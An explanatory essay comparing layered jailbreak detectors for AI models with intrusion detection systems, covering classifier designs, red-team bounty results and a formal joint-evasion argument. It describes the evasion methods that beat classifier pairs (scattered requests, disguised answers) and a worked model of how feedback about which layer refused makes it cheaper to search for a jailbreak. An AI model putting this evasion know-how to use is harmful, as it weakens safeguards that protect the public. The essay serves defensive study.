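# Layered jailbreak detectors and the lessons of intrusion detection

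## What jailbreak detectors and intrusion detectors do

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse requests that could help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, but this training does not stop everyone. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. Companies therefore add detectors, which are automated classifiers that score a request, an answer or both, and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run several detectors together. It is an open question whether several detectors protect a model better than one does, or only protect it in a different way.

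People who work in network security have dealt with the same question for longer. Since the mainframe era, organizations have run intrusion detection systems (IDS), software that monitors network traffic or computer activity for signs of attack. Like the operators of jailbreak detectors, IDS operators face attacks hidden in a large volume of harmless activity, and attackers who change their methods once they know what the software looks for.

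### One request through a guarded model

An earlier Anthropic design used an input classifier to check a user's question to Claude and a separate output classifier to check the answer as Claude wrote it. Neither classifier had both the question and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around this pair by making the harm detectable only when the two were read together. Some scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text, so the input classifier didn't flag it. Others had the model answer in a disguised form that made sense only to a reader who also had the question.

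Anthropic's researchers then built an exchange classifier, a detector that reads the model's answer together with the request that produced it. It scores the question first, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model writes, each time taking the question into account. The researchers compared the two designs by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The older pair of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. The comparison is uncertain because two is a small count. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the old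 output classifier did, and the system cost about 50% more to run, so some of the gain may come from size. Even so, the single detector did better than the pair, so the number of layers was a poor guide to which design was stronger.

A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token, instead of the text. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word does not cut off a harmless answer.

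If no detector flags the exchange, the user reads the answer without knowing that a check took place. If one does, the company decides what happens next, and it can refuse outright. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a fallback instead. The classifiers stop Fable 5 from responding, a less capable model (at that time Claude Opus 4.8) answers in its place, and the user is notified of the switch. The company reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. For requests about developing frontier language models, however, Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's answers without telling users, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". A silent limit gives an attacker less information about where the threshold is, but it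 also gives an honest user a worse answer without explaining why.

### Thresholds and the four outcomes

A detector produces a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be before anything happens. Each request is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Take an invented day on which 10,000 requests reach a model and 100 of them are harmful:

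| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts.

- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector does not flag: 10 of 100, or 10%.
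- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 90 of 189, or about 48%.

Security writers usually call a false alarm a false positive and a miss a false negative. The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, because both involve harmless requests that set off the detector. But precision also depends on the base rate. Here the detector wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

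If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector might catch 97 of the 100 harmful requests but flag 500 of the harmless ones. Young, in the university lecture slides *Foundations of Computer Security*, remarks that it is easy to build an intrusion detector that catches every attack, and just as easy to build one that never raises a false alarm. The first can flag everything and the second can flag nothing, but it is hard to build one detector that does both. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that no operator can eliminate both kinds of error, and that reducing one usually increases the other. They add that many organizations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, so their staff spend more time sorting real attacks from harmless events.

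Anthropic made the same choice for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe pass. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Honest users lose some answers as a result, but a jailbreak that only slightly beats the classifiers may get the attacker only an answer that the company would have been willing to give.

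Moving a threshold trades one error for the other. A better detector, usually obtained by retraining, can reduce both. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By August 2026 it had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should catch and retrained the classifier on new examples. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. It gives no miss rate for either classifier, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from more lenient rules.

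Dual-use research also makes the rows of the table harder to fill in. A virologist working on a vaccine may ask the same question as a weapons maker. After the August update, the classifier still blocks that question by design. The flag is correct under the company's rules, because the topic is in scope, but it is a false alarm if judged by the virologist's intent. Published error rates depend on which of these two standards the company used.

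A more practical difficulty is that live traffic, unlike an invented example, has no labels showing which requests are harmful. An operator can count how many requests the system refuses, and since nearly all traffic is harmless, that number puts a rough ceiling on false alarms. But the operator can't count the harmful requests that the system missed, so estimates of misses have to come from people who attack the system on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report refusals as a share of ordinary traffic and vulnerabilities per thousand red-team attempts. Those figures describe two different populations, ordinary users and hired attackers, so they can't be combined into a table like the one above.

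### Two ways of joining detectors

Anthropic's older pair of classifiers worked as parallel layers, in which a flag from any one detector blocks the request. Parallel layers are meant to catch more harmful exchanges, since one gets through only if every detector misses it. But each new layer also adds false alarms, because any detector can block a harmless exchange by itself. To limit the total number of false alarms, an operator has to raise the individual thresholds, which removes some of the protection that the extra layer was meant to add.

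A cascade runs detectors in sequence to limit false alarms and computation. The first stage uses little computation and passes only suspicious cases to a second stage, which uses more and makes the decision. Because a flag from the first stage leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, the operator can make that stage very sensitive without annoying many users. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and other engineering work, the cascade cut the exchange classifier's computation by a factor of 5.4. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before.

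For their production system, the researchers replaced the first stage with a probe. They tested the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one exchange for every 110 the probe escalated. If the probe had blocked exchanges on its own at that threshold, it would have interrupted roughly one in eighteen, which is too many for a commercial product.

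A cascade has a weakness that parallel layers do not: if the first stage lets a harmful exchange pass, the better detector never checks it. An attacker who can reliably stay below the first threshold therefore evades both stages. For this reason, the researchers set the first threshold of their earlier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal red-teaming. In OpenAI's version, as they describe it, a fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines whatever the first one flags. To get past a first filter of that kind, an attacker would have to hide the subject altogether, because even innocent biology questions go to the second tier.

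Real systems mix the two arrangements. In Anthropic's production cascade, the final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted sum, 55% from the first-stage probe and 45% from the second-stage classifier, so a strong signal from either can outweigh a weak opposing signal from the other. The model's own training to refuse works like another parallel layer, because a harmful request has to evade the detectors and also get the model to answer.

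### How intrusion detection works

*Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bace and Mell, 2001), an earlier NIST guide, divides an intrusion detection system into three parts: a source of information about events, a method of analyzing them, and a response. Jailbreak detectors have the same parts, and their designs differ in each.

Analysis comes in two main kinds. Signature detection compares events with patterns that correspond to known attacks. It is simple and raises relatively few false alarms, but it catches only attacks that somebody has already described. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a signature that identifies a malicious e-mail attachment by its file name, which an attacker can evade by adding one digit to the name. Anomaly detection records normal activity over days or weeks and then flags large departures from it. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it can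 also raise a false alarm about harmless activity that didn't occur during the learning period, such as a monthly maintenance job that moves huge files. A patient attacker can also increase malicious activity so slowly that a self-adjusting system comes to treat it as normal.

A trained jailbreak classifier doesn't exactly fit either signature detection or anomaly detection. Its designers train it on examples of what they want to block, much as a signature writer starts from known attacks, but it can also score wording that appears in none of those examples. How well it does this for an entirely new kind of attack is an empirical question, which red-teamers spend their time testing.

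The older guides also describe a limit that the classifier pair shares. Scarfone and Mell note that simple signature systems cannot match a request with its response, so they miss attacks made of several events when no single event looks suspicious. Network engineers addressed this by tracking the state of a whole session and pairing each request with its response, which took far more computing power. Anthropic's exchange classifier made much the same tradeoff about two decades later.

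An intrusion detection system gets its information from the network or from a host, meaning an individual computer. A network-based system monitors traffic, and one sensor can cover many machines. But it cannot read encrypted traffic, and most such systems in 2001 could not determine whether an attack had worked. Bace and Mell explain that administrators had to inspect each machine by hand. A host-based system runs on the computer it protects and can detect which files and processes an attack touched. It takes more work to manage, and an attacker who takes over the computer may be able to switch it off. A classifier that reads text from outside the model resembles a network sensor, and a probe, which reads what happens inside the model, resembles a host-based system. Scarfone and Mell advise most organizations to use both network and host monitoring, since each detects some events that the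 other cannot.

Jailbreak detectors and intrusion detectors differ most in how they respond to a suspected attack. Some intrusion systems, called intrusion prevention systems, can cut a connection by themselves. Many of the commercial products that Bace and Mell surveyed only raised alarms, which an analyst investigated before deciding what to do. A jailbreak detector usually acts within the conversation, before any person has looked, so a false alarm denies the user an answer instead of taking up an analyst's time.

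### What defense in depth means

Security engineers call the use of several safeguards together "defense in depth." The term was originally military, and EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* keeps some of that meaning by describing layers as a way to slow an attack so that the defender has time to notice and respond. NIST's glossary defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that combines "people, technology, and operations" to set up barriers across many layers of an organization. Other official definitions are narrower. Oman's definition, included in Fraunhofer's multi-country collection *Defence in Depth*, covers only the use of multiple layers to guard against the failure of a single component.

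Anthropic uses the term for a set of safety mechanisms, none of them perfect alone, that together make a model very hard to misuse. Its list includes the model's training, the classifiers, and the analysis of misuse patterns after conversations end. A stack of classifiers with nobody behind it could meet Oman's definition but not NIST's, which requires people as well as technology. Even Oman's narrower definition requires more than multiple layers, because a second detector guards against the failure of the first only if it still works in the cases where the first one fails.

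People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what layered jailbreak detectors achieve. Some think the layers give real protection, because each catches some of what the others miss and an attacker has to beat them all. Others think the layers amount to one larger detector. In their view, an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defense, needs only joint evasion, which means finding a single input that gets past every detector and still yields what the attacker wants. A third group thinks detectors mainly delay attackers and leave evidence, so their value depends on whether someone is watching and can act before an attacker succeeds.

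## The case that layered detectors give real protection

Supporters of layered detectors think they can work even if every layer is imperfect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's first classifiers, explains the idea with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an attack gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. On this view, a new layer is worth adding if it stops some attacks that the others miss, and if beating the whole stack then takes more time and skill than most attackers have.

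Detectors also don't need to stop every harmful answer. A person with no scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives such a person serious help only if it answers most of their questions reliably and in detail. Anthropic therefore tests its classifiers mainly against universal jailbreaks and can tolerate a jailbreak that gets only one question answered.

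The researchers illustrate this with a simple model of a harmful project that takes many steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the project has ten steps, the chance of a detailed answer at every one is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. An attacker who has a universal jailbreak can expect it to keep working, so the 0.6% figure no longer applies. The argument therefore depends on universal jailbreaks being hard to find, and most of the evidence for this view is about that difficulty.

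### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their detectors on data generated from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. The chemical weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote questions under each rule, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate more training data without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

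The designers used this data to train the older pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The designers meant each classifier to cover a weakness of the other. For example, they trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code, because the output classifier might not recognize a harmful answer written in that code.

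To test the pair, Anthropic ran a public bounty program through HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside security testers. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and roughly 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It told them how the system was built and, for most of the program, let them try again after learning which of their answers had passed. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

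Participants sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the full detail was required, no report answered more than five. Some of the best reports scored well because of a weakness in the grading, which could give very long answers points for length alone. The researchers therefore believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

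However, this prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is well on the way to flagging everything, which would catch every attack but make the detector useless. The bounty program showed that classifiers could resist thousands of hours of skilled attack, but not that they could do so in a product people would want to use.

The same project also measured what each layer adds. The researchers ran a random sample of the participants' attacks against versions of the system with different layers switched on. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the attacks, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so much that they no longer asked for the dangerous information. Training the model to refuse lowered the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered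 it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers, as the Swiss cheese model predicts. But participants had written these attacks to beat both classifiers at once. If they had faced only the input classifier, they could have concentrated on it, and the rate would probably have been higher than 2%.

Anthropic then built a second version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, reset thresholds and a longer list of permitted topics. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On an automated test that included kinds of attack absent from the training data, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, the tests used collections of existing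 attacks, and no bounty hunters spent weeks looking for new ones. Anthropic had therefore shown resistance to human attackers and a low refusal rate, but in two different systems. It still had to show both in the same system, which it tried to do over the following year.

### From a pair of classifiers to a probe and a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues started from the attacks that beat the older pair. Those attacks make the model less accurate, because it has to reassemble a scattered question and disguise its answer. The researchers measured this loss with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of them right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People who favor layered defenses count this loss as part of the protection, since an attacker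 who has to use such methods may end up with a wrong answer. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gap between the two attacks is worrying. If one attack reduces accuracy so much less than another, attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

The exchange classifier was the first step in repairing the design. The researchers used their ordinary input classifier unchanged, because they found it also worked well when it could read the answer. Bounty hunters found one jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. They had found four against the older pair of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own count.

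The second step was the cascade, which reduced compute as intended. But the smaller first-stage classifier still had to read all the traffic, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. Any further large saving had to come from that stage, so the third step replaced the classifier with a probe.

The probe has to score every token while the model is still writing, but the researchers only had labels marking whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. Many harmful answers begin with ordinary sentences, so if training treats every token in a harmful exchange as harmful, the probe learns to flag ordinary openings. The researchers therefore gave each token a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's own score for it. The tokens that already score high dominate training on a harmful exchange, and the harmless opening has little effect. The same weighting heavily penalizes any momentary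 high score in a harmless exchange. This suits the system in practice, because a single confident flag is enough to cut off an answer.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers, apparently because the probe's errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which usually makes results look better than they are. That probably mattered little here, since averaging the two scores worked nearly as well.

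The production system keeps this combination in its weighted final score. An uncertain flag from one detector therefore needs some support from the other, which reduces false alarms. Because the scores are combined, an attacker whose exchange reaches the second stage has to beat one score instead of two.

Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table compares the four systems. The intervals in its fourth column come from a standard Poisson calculation.

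| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts (95% interval) | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
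| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production system clearly saves computing power, using less than a twentieth as much as the older pair, and it refuses slightly less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so the fairer comparison shows a much smaller improvement.

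It is harder to tell how much safer the newer systems are. A Poisson interval treats the discoveries as independent events occurring at a constant rate, and gives the range of rates that fit the number observed. One discovery, for instance, fits any expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing by 198,000 attempts gives a range from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which covers most of the range for the older pair. All four intervals overlap. If the four systems were equally easy to break, at the overall rate of 12.4 vulnerabilities per million attempts, the expected counts would be about 8.6, 2.8, 7.1 and 2.5. The testers found 13, 2, 5 and 1.

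Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is more useful. If the older pair and the production system were equally weak, a split at least as favorable to the production system as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time, because the older pair faced many more attempts. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were as weak as the older pair, a result at least that favorable to them would occur a little under 5% of the time. The newer designs are probably better than the older pair, but the counts are far too small to rank the three newer ones.

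The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals because a tester who finds one good method can submit several variations of it, so the discoveries were not really independent. The tests also differed. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic raised the top bounty to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight target questions. Those changes should have helped the testers, which would make the low counts more impressive. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting them. It also stopped deducting attempts from testers' credits. If testers made more attempts as a result, the rate per attempt would fall even if the system were no stronger. The systems also protected different Claude models. The exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus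 4, the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much when they compare the older pair with the exchange classifier, since earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends largely on its classifiers.

A more serious limit is that the table counts only what people in the bounty program found. Expert red-teamers working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. No jailbreak reported through the bounty program for that system had produced answers to every question at the full detail of an unguarded model. The expert findings are consistent with the case for layered defense, which was always that layers raise the effort and skill an attacker needs. But a low count in a bounty program shows what a few hundred motivated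 people are likely to find, and a small expert team may do considerably better.

Both projects also had security holes unrelated to how well a classifier recognizes harm. In the bounty program for the first prototype, one report that looked like a universal jailbreak was actually the result of a software bug, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs and now treat the reliability of the surrounding software as a security requirement. The Swiss cheese picture leaves out the fact that each new layer is also new software to connect correctly.

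### How long expert attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models in cooperation with the companies that make them, has measured effort without relying on a bounty program. Its own experts try to find a universal jailbreak and record how long it takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the biological safeguards. On the second, the experts had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

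The institute links this roughly 40-fold increase to extra layers that several companies had added, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to better safety training and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. A comparison of two systems cannot separate these causes. The attack that broke the first system was also already public, and blocking that attack alone could have turned a 10-minute job into a much longer one.

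*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's red team, gives a comparison that better isolates the effect of safeguards. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to companies' work to protect that domain, such as separate classifiers around the model. This is some of the best evidence that added safeguards make a practical difference. It doesn't cleanly test layers alone, though, because the same domain may also have received more safety training. The institute also notes that a company can block a subject more firmly when the subject has few harmless uses.

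Another result from the institute supports the same conclusion. In a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Protection seems to come mostly from deliberate work on safeguards, so companies probably can't leave the problem to the next generation of more capable models. Protection is also uneven as a result. Among recent models from different companies, Davies reports times of about 30 minutes for some and about five hours for others.

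Jailbreaks that take this long are still far from impossible. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and these attacks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This weakens the hope that jailbreaking always makes a model's answers much worse. Davies calls the number of hours a "pretty rough metric" and adds that whenever defenders improved, the red team developed more sophisticated attacks. Because the hours depend on both sides, and both are improving, a figure from 2025 may not hold for the same system today.

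More recent results, for cybersecurity, are less encouraging. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.6 that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release in July 2026, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of those skills. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and fixed them before release, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. These results show that a company with several layers in place could still have only hours of protection against experts in an area it considered high-risk, though they don't show that the biological safeguards have weakened, since they come from a different domain.

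The institute still sees value in such a delay. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn that a dangerous ability exists and when malicious users can cheaply get hold of it. Other developers eventually build models with the same ability, some with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare before that happens. On this argument, a layered defense only has to hold until those preparations are finished to be worthwhile.

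### The layers around current models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept adding layers, and both now rely on them when deciding who gets access to their most capable models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says it adapted a set of safeguards to each. For that release, it added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to detect cybersecurity abuse. It also used automated red-teaming to search for universal jailbreaks and widened its safeguards to cover what it found.

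For GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI describes a stack of model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live conversation. Much of the new work went into the model itself. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier flagship. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. If the classifiers still catch the same fraction of what reaches them, the whole system should let through about a fifth as many attacks. This estimate would not hold if the attacks that now get past the model are also the hardest for the classifiers to catch.

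OpenAI also improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations. Even an exchange classifier can miss a harmful project if the attacker spreads it over many chats, none of which looks alarming alone. The company is more conservative with accounts it assesses as higher risk, so an attacker's earlier behavior can make later attempts harder. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, which suggests that the gain did not come only from a stricter threshold.

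Anthropic uses access as a layer. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos differs only in its more permissive safeguards. This arrangement lets Anthropic set stricter thresholds on Fable, since at least some of the experts who need the blocked answers can get them through Mythos. It also means that only the safeguards keep ordinary Fable users from the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organizations.

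Anthropic has adjusted those safeguards in response to attacks. After a jailbreak prompted US export controls and the suspension of Fable 5, the company brought the model back in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one known technique, like the catch rate of a signature in an intrusion detection system, and a new technique could get past the classifier more often. Anthropic also published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks when the model returned. For the next version, Fable 5.1, it widened the safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Finding no such jailbreak is stronger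 evidence that none exists if the search was thorough.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the generation before Gemini 4, so Google's current models might perform differently.

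The difference in cost is large enough to matter to an attacker with little money or skill, who would probably turn to one of the weaker models. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with UK AISI's finding jailbreaks in the same family within hours, because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks before release and FAR.AI could test only the attacks it had. The $14,000 is best read as the price below which one set of attacks failed in July 2026. An expert with a new method might need to spend much less.

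## The case that several detectors are one larger evasion problem

Critics of layered detectors accept that each layer stops some attacks, but they argue that an adaptive attacker needs only one input that gets past every layer, and can use each failed attempt to guide the next. On this view, the number of layers matters much less than whether such inputs exist and how hard they are to find.

### Joint evasion as a formal condition

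McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, define the problem for a model with one input detector and one output detector. Each detector gives a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold for each. An attacker who wants the answer to a forbidden question can send any text at all in its place. The attempt succeeds only if three things are true at once:

- The input detector scores the text below its threshold.
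- The output detector scores the model's answer below its threshold.
- The answer is harmful as a reply to the original question, however the attacker disguised it.

Without the third condition, an attacker could claim success for getting a harmless question answered. The same condition fails when a disguise confuses the model so much that its answer is wrong.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) uses a shorter formula for parallel layers. If each detector's score is positive when it flags an input and negative when it doesn't, the stack flags an input whenever the highest score is positive. The stack is therefore mathematically a single detector whose score is the maximum of the individual scores, and an attacker can try to lower that maximum just as they would one detector's score.

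Any set of parallel detectors can be treated as one larger evasion problem, whether the detectors are strong or weak, so this argument can't show that a particular stack is easy to beat. If the operator adds a detector and leaves the other thresholds alone, the set of inputs that evade every detector can't grow. But if the operator raises the other thresholds to hold down false alarms, that set shrinks only if the new detector catches more inputs than the older ones stop catching.

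In any subject with honest uses, some inputs will almost certainly evade all the detectors, because some dual-use questions will pass every detector that lets legitimate researchers work. One of the two question sets that McKenzie and colleagues used in their tests contained many dual-use requests, which an attacker could reword to look legitimate, so they relied more on the other set, whose questions had no plausible honest purpose.

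*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work, because an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that every such filter fails to tell apart from harmless ones. A second proof identifies a setting in which filtering the answers is also computationally intractable. The paper concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The first proof shows that such models exist, but not that any commercial model is one of them. It also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out probes. Still, it means nobody can promise in general that a good enough external filter will stop every attack.

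### When the costs of layers multiply and when they add

If evading inputs exist, detectors protect a system by making those inputs hard to find. Suppose a system has two parallel layers, and each lets through one in a thousand of an attacker's attempts. If the layers make their mistakes independently, one attempt in a million gets past both. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed therefore needs about a million attempts on average.

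Now suppose that each refusal also shows which layer caused it. The attacker can look for something that beats the first layer, which takes about 1,000 attempts, then keep that part and vary the rest until the second layer passes it too, which takes about 1,000 more. The total is about 2,000. The costs of the layers multiply in the blind search and add in the informed one, and the gap widens with every layer:

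| Parallel layers | Average attempts if all refusals look alike | Average attempts if refusals show which layer acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |

A million blind attempts is more than all the testers combined made against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, but one person with a script could make 2,000.

Some of the model's simplifications favor the defender and others favor the attacker. The blind figure assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. It falls if they tend to miss the same attacks, which is an empirical question. The informed figure assumes that the attacker can change what the second layer reads without spoiling what got past the first. If only one change in ten leaves the first part working, the second step takes about 10,000 attempts and the total is 11,000. McKenzie and colleagues saw some interference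 of this kind. Pieces that worked separately sometimes made the language model's answers less useful when combined. Still, 11,000 is only about a ninetieth of a million. Both columns also assume that nobody notices an account collecting thousands of refusals.

Real attackers build on attempts that nearly worked rather than searching at random, especially if they can see a score and not just a refusal. The experiments behind this view therefore measure what skilled attackers achieve against a defense they know about.

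### Ten detectors for altered images

Most of the early experiments were on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017 researchers had repeatedly failed to build classifiers that resisted such images, and many tried to detect the images instead. AI companies did something similar when they put detectors around models they couldn't train to refuse reliably.

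Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven recent papers on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of color photographs of ten kinds of object. They considered three attackers. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew its design and how it was trained but not its exact parameters, and the third knew everything. For each detector they measured distortion, the distance between the altered image and the original. A good detector should force the attacker to make changes large enough for a person to see.

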